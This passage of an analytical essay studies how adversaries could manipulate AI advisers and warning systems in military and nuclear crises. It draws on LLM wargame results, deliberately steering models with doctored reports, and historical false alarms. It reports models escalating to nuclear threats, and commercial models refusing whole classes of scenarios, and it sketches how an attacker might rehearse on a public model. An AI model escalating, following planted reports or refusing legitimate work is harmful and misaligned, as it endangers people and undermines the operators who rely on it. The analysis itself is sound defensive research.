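Payne reports the same figure, 95 per cent (20 of the 21 games), for games in which both sides signalled and for games with tactical nuclear use. But putting forces on alert is very different from firing a weapon. The thresholds are also cumulative, so a model that went straight to threatening a strategic strike apparently counts as having passed the tactical-use threshold, even if it fired nothing. In one game Claude chose such a threat because, it explained, this stayed "below actual nuclear use". The table may therefore overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons.

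The results on all-out war also need careful interpretation, because in a small share of turns the simulation replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were such accidents. It had chosen 950 (a final warning) in one game and 725 (an expanded nuclear campaign) in the other. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war in the tournament.

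The other models did not predict GPT-5.2's change in behavior. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of announcing more than it did and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose the nuclear campaign. Claude made a similar mistake in another game, one turn before the deadline. Both forecasts were reasonable given the full record of play, but that record contained nothing about how GPT-5.2 behaves near a deadline.

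An outsider with access to the same model can simulate an emergency instead of waiting for one. GPT-5.2 passed the 450 threshold in all eight of its games with deadlines. Someone who had run it through a few such games beforehand would have expected this, while someone who had only watched it play for eighteen turns would have expected the opposite. Krishnamurthy's radar observers face the same difficulty when they have watched only routine tracking.

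Some patterns held across all three models. None ever chose one of the eight actions that involved conceding something, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action (a nuclear alert or anything more severe), the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. An opponent would probably fail to frighten such an adviser into recommending a concession, and could often provoke escalation without any special skill. But these were stylised games with winners and losers, and an adviser with different instructions might well concede.

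### Conflicting reports

An opponent can rarely rewrite a headquarters' instructions but can often plant a false report. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the information a model receives contradicts the rest. They gave nine models 136 tactical scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three models then used a checklist to score each decision from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops.

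Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information. When the researchers removed 40 per cent of the sentences, its score fell to 0.74. When they replaced 40 per cent of the data points with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources, it fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction, without weighing the sources or advising caution. They behaved more regularly when a lot of information was missing. If a model no longer had information on the terrain or civilian locations but still had troop numbers, it often just compared the numbers.

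The second habit would be more useful to a manipulator, since a rule that compares troop numbers is easy to predict. If the models really do choose arbitrarily between conflicting reports, they will follow a false report only some of the time. Li and colleagues did not measure which version the models followed, or whether the order, source or wording of the reports affected the choice. A lower score also doesn't show that the model did what the author of the false reports would have wanted. Any adviser would make worse decisions if 40 per cent of the information were false, so without a human comparison it isn't clear how much of the drop is due to the model.

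The same study found that the models' refusals also followed a pattern. The three closed commercial models refused all scenarios based on the Arab–Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union. An opponent who knew which subjects trigger refusals could in principle stop an adviser from responding at a bad moment. However, military customers are likely to remove this behaviour first because it is easy to notice.

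### Shifting the odds

The models seem harder to exploit because their answers are erratic, but easier because their sensitivities are stable. A third party that needs one particular recommendation on one particular day can't rely on a model that changes its answer a third of the time when asked again, but a state that only wants to make a bad recommendation more likely doesn't need that reliability.

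Jensen and colleagues provide the best available measure of how far wording can push a model toward escalation. They added two sentences to some of their escalation prompts, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The effects are small for such heavy-handed sentences, and an outsider would first have to get similar words into the material the model reads.

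Two of the three models whose answers shifted, DeepSeek and GLM, were also the least consistent of the eight. This may be because a small push will hardly ever change an answer that a model gives 99 times out of 100, but can change many answers when they are evenly split. Instability may then be a sign that a model is open to influence on a particular question, even though it makes any single answer harder to predict. Eight models are too few to establish this, and the third model that shifted, GPT-5.2, was one of the more consistent.

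Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly recommends boarding a ship in 10 per cent of cases and that a doctored report raises this to 18 per cent. On any one occasion the manipulator will still fail more than four times out of five. Over ten independent occasions, the chance of at least one wrong recommendation is

1 − 0.82¹⁰ = 0.86

or 86 per cent. Without any manipulation it would be 65 per cent. Most of the danger in this example comes from the model's ordinary errors, and the manipulator adds to it. The manipulator also runs a risk each time, because every failed attempt leaves a doctored report that somebody may examine.

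On present evidence, a shared model is predictable enough for this kind of influence, but not for triggering a specific order at a specific moment. How useful even this influence is depends on how much the owner's private changes alter the model. In the experiments, changing a few words sometimes had a larger effect than anything an outsider could do.

To test deliberate steering, researchers would have to name the attacker's target response in advance and compare how often the model gave it after the attacker's input and after an ordinary report. The attacker could use only things an outsider can influence. The attacker would rehearse on the public version of the model, and the researchers would then run the test on a version with private instructions, documents and fine-tuning that the attacker had never seen. The difference in success rate between the two versions would show how much protection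 the private additions give. The researchers would also have to record attempts that produced the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

Such an experiment needs many more runs than the crisis games have used. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a rate of 10 per cent from one of 18 per cent takes about 290 runs of each version. Rivera and colleagues and Elbaum and Panter each ran ten games per condition. A research team could afford the larger number, and so could an intelligence service rehearsing on a rented model.

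None of the crisis studies described here did all of this. Jensen and colleagues measured a push in a known direction, but only on the models they had designed it for and without an attacker. Li and colleagues fed the models false reports but did not try to produce a particular decision. Bissey and colleagues tried to induce chosen orders, but in game-playing agents whose inputs they could alter directly. A suitable experiment may exist in classified work or elsewhere in a fast-growing literature. Such an experiment would also need officers who read the model's advice under realistic time pressure, because a steered recommendation has no effect if they reject it.

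## What could an adversary do with a known response rule?

An adversary who knows a system's response rule could use it to provoke a chosen response, avoid a response, exhaust the system's owner, or set off false alarms until nobody trusts the system. Provoking a chosen response is the most demanding of these, since it takes the most knowledge and leaves the least room for mistakes.

### Avoiding, exhausting and discrediting

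The imaginary warship's program recommends a radio warning once an approaching aircraft is less than 300 seconds away. A pilot who wants no response doesn't need to know that figure. If he has watched the ship ignore a dozen aircraft that stayed at least 400 seconds away, he can stay that far away too, as long as the ship's owner hasn't changed the threshold since. He can't come any closer without risking a response.

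An adversary trying to exhaust an owner needs an input that often draws an expensive response, and a rough idea of what each side pays. Suppose a decoy costs $10,000 and draws a $1 million missile one time in five. Each decoy then costs the owner $200,000 on average, and the adversary doesn't have to understand why the other four drew no missile. Russia's decoys over Ukraine work on this principle.

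Soviet and Russian officers have written about such methods for decades under the name reflexive control. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, defines it as giving an opponent specially prepared information so that he voluntarily makes the decision the sender wants. The target can be a person or a computer. One method listed by the theorist M. D. Ionov, a retired general, is to force an enemy into retaliation that uses up forces, equipment and time. Thomas reports, without testing the claim, that some Russians believe Washington did this to Moscow in the 1980s with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme, by drawing the Soviet Union into spending it could not afford.

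An adversary can discredit a warning system by repeatedly triggering it and letting the owner find that nothing was there. The adversary has to know both what triggers the system and how the owner reacts to false alarms. The attempt works if the owner raises the threshold or starts ignoring alarms, but it helps the owner if they identify and repair the sensor that failed. Exercises that appear to follow a routine plan, another item on Ionov's list, could make an opponent less responsive to warnings in a similar way.

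Some officers already distrust such systems. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports a table-top exercise on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders about nuclear weapons. The players had more confidence in advice from people than in advice from machines. The paper also describes a "liar's dividend" for attackers who corrupt data. Once the owner knows that some of the data is false, they doubt the true data too, and decisions may stall.

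Distrust of an algorithm can give way to automation bias. According to research cited by the nuclear strategy scholar James Johnson in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, people are slow to trust an algorithm, but as its record improves, they keep trusting it even when evidence suggests it is wrong. If so, an adversary would find a new system easier to discredit and one with years of good service more useful for provocation.

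An adversary who wants to provoke a response needs to know far more. They must get the right input to the system, get the response past its officers, and have some idea of what happens next. A failed attempt may have no effect, but it may also expose the adversary or set off something larger than they wanted.

### A warning rule that leaves out deception

The designers of a warning rule can make provocation easier without any fault in the sensors. Suppose a country's software reads two sensors and raises the readiness of its forces when the probability of attack reaches 90 per cent. All the numbers here are invented. On any one day, the chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent. Each sensor raises an alarm in 95 per cent of attacks and on 1 per cent of quiet days. If the sensors' errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack after two alarms:

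0.001 × 0.95² ÷ (0.001 × 0.95² + 0.999 × 0.01²) = 0.90

Ten million days would include 10,000 attacks, and both sensors would go off for 9,025 of them. Both would also go off by accident on 999 of the other 9,990,000 days. About nine in ten double alarms are therefore real, so the software raises readiness. If only one sensor goes off, the probability of an attack is about half of 1 per cent, and the software leaves readiness unchanged.

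Now allow a 0.1 per cent chance, on any quiet day, that somebody is faking both signals. That adds 9,990 double alarms, ten times as many as the accidents:

0.001 × 0.95² ÷ (0.001 × 0.95² + 0.999 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01²)) = 0.45

Given the same two alarms, an attack is now slightly less likely than not, even though the sensors are as good as before. The software's estimate of 90 per cent relied on both sensors rarely giving false alarms at the same time by accident, but a forger can trigger both deliberately. A rule that ignores deception therefore assigns its highest probabilities of attack to the pattern a forger would try to produce.

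Adding sensors doesn't necessarily help, because their number matters much less than whether one person could deceive them all. With a third sensor of the same quality, three alarms would raise the original rule's figure from 90 to 99.9 per cent. If the forger can fake all three, the true figure rises only from 45 to 46 per cent, and adding a fourth that the forger can also fake lowers it to 45 again. If the forger can't fake the third sensor, the true figure after three alarms is 99 per cent.

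Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated the same effect for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. In their model, a witness at a properly run line-up picks out a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. If the police run the line-up badly, 90 per cent of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. Before any witness testifies, the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. If 1 per cent of line-ups are badly run, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 per cent certain. Even if only one in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Bad line-ups occur at random in this model, but a forger can choose when to act.

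The chance of forgery also depends on who knows the rule. An outsider who doesn't know that two particular signals raise readiness has little reason to fake them. If someone learns this and the chance of forgery rises to 1 per cent, two alarms mean only an 8 per cent chance of attack. Once faked alarms greatly outnumber accidental ones, the chance that the alarms indicate a real attack depends almost entirely on how likely an attack was beforehand compared with a forgery, which the owner can't learn from the sensors.

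Accounting for deception in the rule also has a drawback. At 45 per cent the software never raises readiness on two alarms, so it no longer responds to the 9,025 real attacks that both sensors catch. An adversary planning a real attack would benefit from that, and could encourage it by letting the owner discover a few forgeries. The owner might lower the threshold to restore the warning, but would then raise readiness for more of the fakes.

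### Who would want escalation?

A government that has already decided to attack may want its opponent to fire first. If the opponent has an automated defence that fires on a predictable cue, the government could trigger it at a convenient time and have genuine footage of the opponent firing. It would have to hide that it provoked the shot, which is difficult if the opponent recorded the approach. Ionov's methods include provocative manoeuvres and ultimatums, so officers have at least considered similar tactics. However, Thomas gives no case of a government using an opponent's software this way, and Ionov wanted to make the enemy decide badly in a conflict already under way.

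A government that wants a concession could trigger an alert on the other side and offer to de-escalate in return. Johnson, in *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, uses fictional clashes in the Taiwan Strait to argue for a "brinkmanship model", in which the fear of mutual destruction gives states a reason to take military risks for political or territorial gain. But the alert has to frighten the opponent's leaders into giving way, and it may make them less willing to. None of the language models in Payne's tournament chose a concession, even when losing. Human leaders might be more flexible, or might find it harder to back down in public once their forces are on alert.

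A third party could try to provoke a war between two other states, which is called catalytic escalation. During the Cold War, people feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No such war happened, and Johnson (2021) acknowledges in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that many considered the idea unworkable. He thinks AI makes it more plausible, because someone who can corrupt the information that two nuclear powers rely on doesn't need a nuclear weapon.

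Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, published by the Modern War Institute, sets out three fictional scenarios that each end with a state striking first. In one, a group mounts a cyber operation against two rival states and makes each believe the other is responsible, which Johnson calls a double-sided attack. In another, somebody floods social media and open-source mapping sites with false images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move. In the last, hackers leak a fake video to one state's AI-supported intelligence system, showing the rival's generals plotting a first strike.

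Johnson notes that the story could end differently if software exposed the false images in time or the accused state reassured its rival through a private channel. The scenarios also assume that leaders who can't verify a report will attack anyway, which is the step that most needs evidence. Johnson mentions a real case from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, Israel's defence ministry called the report false, and the dispute did not escalate further.

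A more serious attempt was made by telephone during the Mumbai attacks, which began on 26 November 2008 and killed 171 people. India blamed Pakistani militants. Two days after the attacks began, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, made threats to Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. Dawn's *Jailed militant’s hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reports that a year later investigators identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant with a secret mobile phone in a Pakistani jail, and said he wanted to raise tension between the two countries. He had first rung Mukherjee's office posing as Zardari, and officials there began checking who he was. He then got through to Zardari and Pakistan's army chief, but US security checks stopped him from reaching the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice.

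After a hoax call to Zardari in 2008, Pakistan put its air force on "highest alert" for 24 hours, according to a newspaper account that a diplomat with knowledge of the calls confirmed to Reuters. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* reports that Pakistani officials said at the time that fighters had scrambled, and that Rice rang Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the call. Investigators concluded that one call really had come from India's foreign ministry, which was checking on the hoax. That attempt to verify one fake call may have accidentally made another more convincing.

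Parts of the story remain doubtful. The investigators are unnamed, and the Pakistani army's spokesman told Dawn that he could not believe the report. Mukherjee denied making the call and accused Pakistan of leaking the story, according to Reuters' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008). But if the investigators are right, a prisoner with no knowledge of anyone's software put a nuclear-armed state's air force on alert by calling when an Indian threat was easy to believe. Raising the initial chance of attack from 0.1 to 1 per cent has a similar effect in the toy warning rule. After two alarms, the chance of attack is then 89 per cent instead of 45, even with the same allowance for forgery. The case also counts against the scenarios, since Pakistan's leaders waited and nobody attacked.

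An adversary can also cause escalation unintentionally. The PALLADIUM engineers wanted to measure a radar's sensitivity, but Cuban fighters took off to shoot down an aircraft that wasn't there. An intelligence service that wants to observe an alert, or an air force that wants its opponent to waste missiles, may misjudge what the other side will do next. Such motives require the least unusual assumptions, because states have probed one another's defences for decades and consider it routine.

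### The danger to the provoker

A sane government seems to have little reason to do any of this to a country with nuclear weapons, since it would be the obvious target of any response. If a nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad for the government as a concession would be good, the provocation is worth trying only if the chance of war is below one in 1,000. To establish that from experience with 95 per cent confidence, the government would need about 3,000 similar provocations without a war. It would have to rely on simulations instead, and its survival would then depend on how closely they matched the opponent.

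I would expect this danger to deter a state seeking a pretext or a concession if its leaders think clearly. Governments that estimate the danger correctly will mostly stay out, so those that go ahead will mostly be ones that underestimate it. A government may also try to provoke a conventional system, such as a ship's gun or a border drone, and believe that this cannot lead to a nuclear response. Deliberate provocation of a nuclear power is therefore likely to involve a misjudgement too.

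The objection is weaker against a third party, which hopes that others will do the fighting. The third party must stay hidden, and Johnson thinks the difficulty of tracing a cyberattack would help. The hoax caller did not stay hidden. Dawn reports that investigators had their findings within hours and that intelligence agencies raided the jail the next morning. A state caught in the same way would have faced two angry nuclear powers, and perhaps fallout from their war.

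A small group with extreme aims has less to lose but also fewer means. Johnson concedes that an attack on nuclear warning systems would probably be beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make it easier. Spreading false reports takes much less skill. In 2017, someone sent fake alerts ordering US military personnel to leave South Korea, and Johnson takes this as a sign that people will inevitably try to provoke a nuclear confrontation through social media. The case doesn't support so strong a claim, because he doesn't establish who sent the alerts or why.

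### When two automated systems respond to each other

If the provoked system's response becomes an input to an automated system on the other side, the exchange can continue without anyone choosing the inputs. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls the extreme case a "flash war". He told 80,000 Hours that the interactions would be so fast that people would struggle to control the escalation. The comparison is with the stock market's flash crash of 2010, but Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly.

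Simple rules are enough to produce a spiral. Suppose country A's software launches 1.5 patrol drones for every one it sees from country B, and B's software launches 0.8 for every one it sees from A. If B has 10 drones in the air, A sends 15, and B then sends 12. Each round multiplies B's drones by

1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2

and after ten rounds B would have 62. If a round takes two seconds, that is 20 seconds. But if B's figure is 0.6 instead of 0.8, each round multiplies its drones by 0.9, and after ten rounds it has between three and four. B launches fewer drones than it sees in both versions, so neither side's engineers need have written a rule that looks aggressive.

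Neither program has to malfunction for this to happen. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) points out that people can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while autonomous systems follow their programming even when it no longer makes sense. Nobody can recall drones that have lost contact with their operators, and the other side may be unable to tell whether a commander ordered the action it has just seen. CNAS still expects people to keep control of the response to most incidents. That would slow an exchange down, but the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that a person who intervenes halfway through could make it worse by making it less predictable.

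No flash war has occurred, and the market comparison has limits. Trading programs can exchange orders thousands of times a minute, while ships and aircraft take time to move and each side has a finite number of missiles. The idea of a flash war fits cyber operations and swarms of small drones better than it fits fleets.

An attacker who wants to use such an exchange must also predict the second and third moves. Someone who knows A's figure of 1.5 still can't tell whether ten drones will become 62 or fewer than four, because that depends on B. Prediction is harder still when people or language models are involved. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, one run of a model predicted its next answer to the same question about two times in three. If each move in a crisis were that predictable, and the errors were independent, the attacker would correctly predict three moves in a row only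 about 30 per cent of the time. Predictions would probably be less reliable in a real crisis, since each move changes the question.

Russian theorists have met the same difficulty. Colonel S. Leonenko, as Thomas describes his work, assigns each side a degree based on how deeply it models the other. A side that ignores its opponent has a degree of zero, one that predicts an opponent who isn't predicting back has a degree of one, and one that allows for being predicted has a degree of two. The side with the higher degree should win. But an attacker can't easily tell what the opponent's degree is, and Ionov warned that an enemy may notice the attempt and start manipulating in return. Leonenko also thought computers might make reflexive control harder by helping an opponent calculate the options and see through the deception.

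These limits on foresight are a strong objection to any plan that needs escalation to stop at a chosen point, such as a plan to create a pretext or win a concession. They matter less to a third party that would be satisfied with any fighting, because it only has to predict that the conflict will escalate, not how far. They won't deter an actor who expects a small response and hasn't thought about what would follow it. Little research has examined how such an exchange would develop around nuclear systems. Wehsener and colleagues found that earlier work had described the weaknesses of NC3 and assumed that attacking it would cause escalation, without establishing how much or by what path.

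## Could such manipulation reach a nuclear decision?

A manipulator could try to deceive a nuclear warning system directly. They could also influence leaders' decisions before any warning arrives, by corrupting intelligence or provoking conventional fighting. Warning systems have produced convincing false alarms, apparently by accident, and officers recognized them as false within minutes. The indirect methods are the more plausible danger because they involve more software and offer fewer chances for a quick check.

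### From a launch to a decision

Any public outline of NC3 simplifies it, as Shanahan (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and that many conventional sensors and networks also feed into them.

The process starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust and radars that pick up the missile later in its flight. By the 1970s, the satellites gave the United States 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet launch, compared with about 15 from the older radars, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Software already filters the data at this stage, using hand-written rules to identify a launch and work out the trajectory before passing the result to people for validation,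 as Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*.

The reports then go to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. A program there called Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. It has to decide which readings belong to the same object and which to ignore. Officers then confer about whether the attack is real. If they think it may be, they bring in the president, who chooses a response with his advisers.

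A US president would have little time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department, puts the flight time of a long-range missile between the United States and Russia or China at about 30 minutes, and the time needed to carry out the president's order at 5 to 15 minutes. If officers take five minutes to describe the attack, the president has 10 to 20 minutes to decide. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave less time.

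Software that ranks threats or makes recommendations has more scope to influence a decision in the days or weeks before a launch. Mishra and Reiner describe programs that search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of tension, and others that estimate the threat from the movements of forces. They write that armed forces often use language software this way, but name no system that does. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command told the Senate that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or executing the president's decision. But an officer can meet that requirement and still pass on only what a program has selected.

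### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The warning was more convincing than earlier false ones. According to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), it looked like a strike meant to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The computers automatically sent the warning to other command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Software that NORAD used to test its computers by simulating an attack had somehow got into the live display. The National Security Archive reports that NORAD's commander later admitted his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

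Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter what stopped the alarm, in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at the bomber command and the Pentagon received data directly from the sensors as well as from NORAD's computers, and within a minute they noticed that the two disagreed. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although the display showed more than 200. Brown wrote that officials dismissed the threat in under six minutes and that nuclear forces did not go on higher alert. However, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

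Other accounts are less reassuring. In a later publication, the National Security Archive states that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. By Brown's account, officials had already dismissed the threat by then. The two accounts may start from different moments, or different headquarters may have reached different conclusions. Robert Gates, who worked on the White House staff at the time, wrote in his memoirs that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third phone call that it was a false alarm. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and three phone calls are hard to fit into the six minutes in Brown's account.

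Brown assured Carter that the system corrected errors before they spread dangerously. Seven months later, a faulty chip at NORAD replaced some of the zeros in routine messages with 2s, so the messages reported 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off the response after the sensors again showed nothing unusual.

In both years, the error entered the system after the sensors had collected their data, so anyone with direct access to that data could discover the error by checking it. An adversary who broke into the computers at the same point would have faced the same check. Programs that merge data from hundreds of sensors into one picture could weaken that check if officers relied on the picture alone. Outsiders cannot tell whether officers still see the separate feeds.

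On 26 September 1983, a sensor error caused a Soviet false alarm when the satellite warning system Oko reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly begin with five missiles, and that radar had not confirmed them. The satellite is usually thought to have detected sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile exhaust. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because his superiors could also have waited a few minutes for radar data.

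There is no evidence that an adversary caused either alarm. An adversary who wanted to produce the 1983 alarm and make it last would have had to fool the satellites and then the radars, which work on different physical principles. As in the toy warning rule, a second sensor helps most when the same forger cannot fake both. But a forger could pick a moment tenser than either of these. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that American officials might have reacted more strongly in 1979 if relations with Moscow had been worse or the Soviets had been testing missiles.

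A false alarm can also give the other side real evidence of danger. Bombers with their engines running look the same whether a real warning or a faulty chip set them off. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the 1979 alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the 1980 alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and begin their own, and an official would not rule it out. A manipulator who triggered one country's alert would therefore not have to fake anything for the second country, but its officers would have to notice the alert.

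### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an American strike killed its leaders before they could retaliate. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, the system would look for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would give launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order.

Accounts differ on how much of this happened without people. The National Security Archive calls Perimeter "semi-automatic". In its account, once the conditions were met, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets, which would then send launch orders to missiles in their silos. Those officers would have been the last human check, cut off from their superiors and with instruments indicating nuclear explosions. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how the system worked and whether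 it was ever fully deployed. McDonnell and colleagues found that Russian military writers insist on keeping humans in the loop, but that it remains unclear how much of the present system is automatic.

The United States also automated part of the process. Horowitz writes that a person had to activate its emergency message system, which then delivered the launch order automatically. Perimeter gave an outsider more to manipulate because its automation began before a human decision rather than after one.

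Even so, someone trying to trigger Perimeter would have had to imitate nuclear explosions and cut off the General Staff at the same time. Imitating the explosions is very hard without nuclear weapons. Bombing of command posts and communications in a conventional war could cut off the General Staff, even if nobody intended to affect nuclear forces. Whether the bunker officers would then have launched depends on the exact conditions, which Russia has not published.

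### RYaN

In 1981 the KGB started a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a Western first strike. KGB officers abroad had to report signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. A later catalogue listed 292 indicators. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, described a KGB computer model that compared Soviet strength with American strength using about 40,000 weighted factors. The model fixed the American score at 100. Soviet experts considered a score of 60 to 70 safe for their own country, and 40 dangerously low. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to about 45.

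The computer score and the indicators measured different things, and a manipulator would have found the indicators easier to influence. Leaving lights on is easier than falsifying the thousands of economic and military figures behind the score. The known distortion came from inside the KGB. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that because Moscow had asked for alarming reports, his colleagues sent in ones they did not believe. Headquarters then took the reports as confirmation.

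In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviets raised the readiness of air units in East Germany and Poland. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. The advisory board later judged that the analysts had been too confident, and historians still disagree about how frightened the leaders were. How much RYaN contributed is also unclear. RYaN resembles today's intelligence software more closely than Perimeter does, because its results informed leaders' general sense of danger and it could not launch anything.

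### Through the intelligence picture

A false report can reach nuclear planners without passing through any part of NC3. Shanahan thinks the risk from large language models is underestimated and more immediate than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests. An analyst might use one to summarise messages, a colleague might put the summary into a wider assessment, and planners might then rely on the assessment without knowing that a model had written part of it. The mistaken report about the Chinese ship's cargo reached the commanders who ordered the boarding in a similar way.

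An error like this can also appear to confirm itself. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that an opponent is or isn't preparing to attack, and then receives three reports that it is. If each source is right four times in five, each report multiplies the odds by four. Three independent reports bring them to

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

or a 98 per cent chance that the opponent is preparing to attack. If all three reports come from the same program's summary of one intercepted message, they are worth no more than one, and the chance is 80 per cent. An outsider who doctored that message would have to deceive only one program, and a leader who didn't know about the shared source would be far too confident.

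McDonnell and colleagues describe how linked programs could cause the same trouble without anyone manipulating them. A program monitoring an opponent's nuclear forces could wrongly flag a routine change as unusual, and a second program could use that result to warn the leader. Because crises are rare, such programs learn mostly from peacetime data, but the same action can mean something different in war. A large cyberattack might be grave in peacetime, but during a war that has already killed thousands, it could be a step down from missile strikes.

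Leaders would usually have more time to question a report about an opponent's intentions than to question a missile warning. But they can check a missile warning against radar, and there may be no comparable way to check a claim about what an opponent intends. Pakistan's leaders faced that difficulty after the hoax call of 2008.

### Through a conventional war

McDonnell and colleagues assume that the most likely path to nuclear use runs through a major conventional war. Some states use the same radars, satellites or communications for both conventional and nuclear forces, which strategists call entanglement. If targeting software recommends striking a radar because it guides air defences, and the same radar also watches for nuclear missiles, the radar's owner may conclude that a nuclear attack is next. A manipulator could in principle get that radar onto the target list without tampering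 with any nuclear system. Officers would still have to approve the strike, and the leaders of the state that owns the radar would have to misunderstand its purpose.

The speed of conventional fighting could do similar damage even without manipulation. Horowitz describes the fear that a state could lose too quickly for its leaders to think carefully about using nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear this might plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning, or authorize commanders in advance to launch, which would leave less time to discover a false alarm. He also gives the counterargument that nuclear plans already assume a conventional war is going badly, so leaders have prepared for hurried decisions.

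In a workshop for Kunertova (2026), *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a foresight study for the Atlantic Council, participants considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by swarms of AI-enabled drones. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and considered a nuclear burst to disable the drones' electronics politically unacceptable for NATO. Kunertova concludes that escalation depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, and that it matters little whether AI was involved. However, the participants were experts in Washington discussing NATO's options, and a government that feared for its survival might choose differently.

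### How worried should anyone be?

Those most worried about AI, including Johnson and the RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, emphasize subversion and speed. McDonnell and colleagues place Geist and Lohn's 2018 study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, among early works that warned of unreliable data, hacking and manipulation, all made worse by the speed of AI. The warning is persuasive partly because nobody has real data on nuclear attacks. The owner of an attack-warning program has to train it on simulated attacks and cannot be sure it works until a real one comes. If an adversary has corrupted the training data, ordinary use may never reveal it. Each side also has a reason to speed up because the other might, and a future officer in Petrov's position may find it harder to overrule a program that has been right for years.

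Johnson's own position is more qualified. McDonnell and colleagues quote him as writing in 2022 that AI is "unlikely to have a material impact" on NC3. He also thought AI could help nuclear forces survive an attack, which might ease the fear of a first strike. His scenarios of catalytic war depend more on false images and leaked videos than on a takeover of the warning system.

Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that states have strong reasons not to automate dangerously. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control of nuclear ones. A state confident that it could strike back after any attack gains little by letting software act faster than people, and it risks an accident by doing so. The Soviets built Perimeter because they feared losing their ability to retaliate, which fits this argument. He also points out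 that earlier detection could give leaders more time to think.

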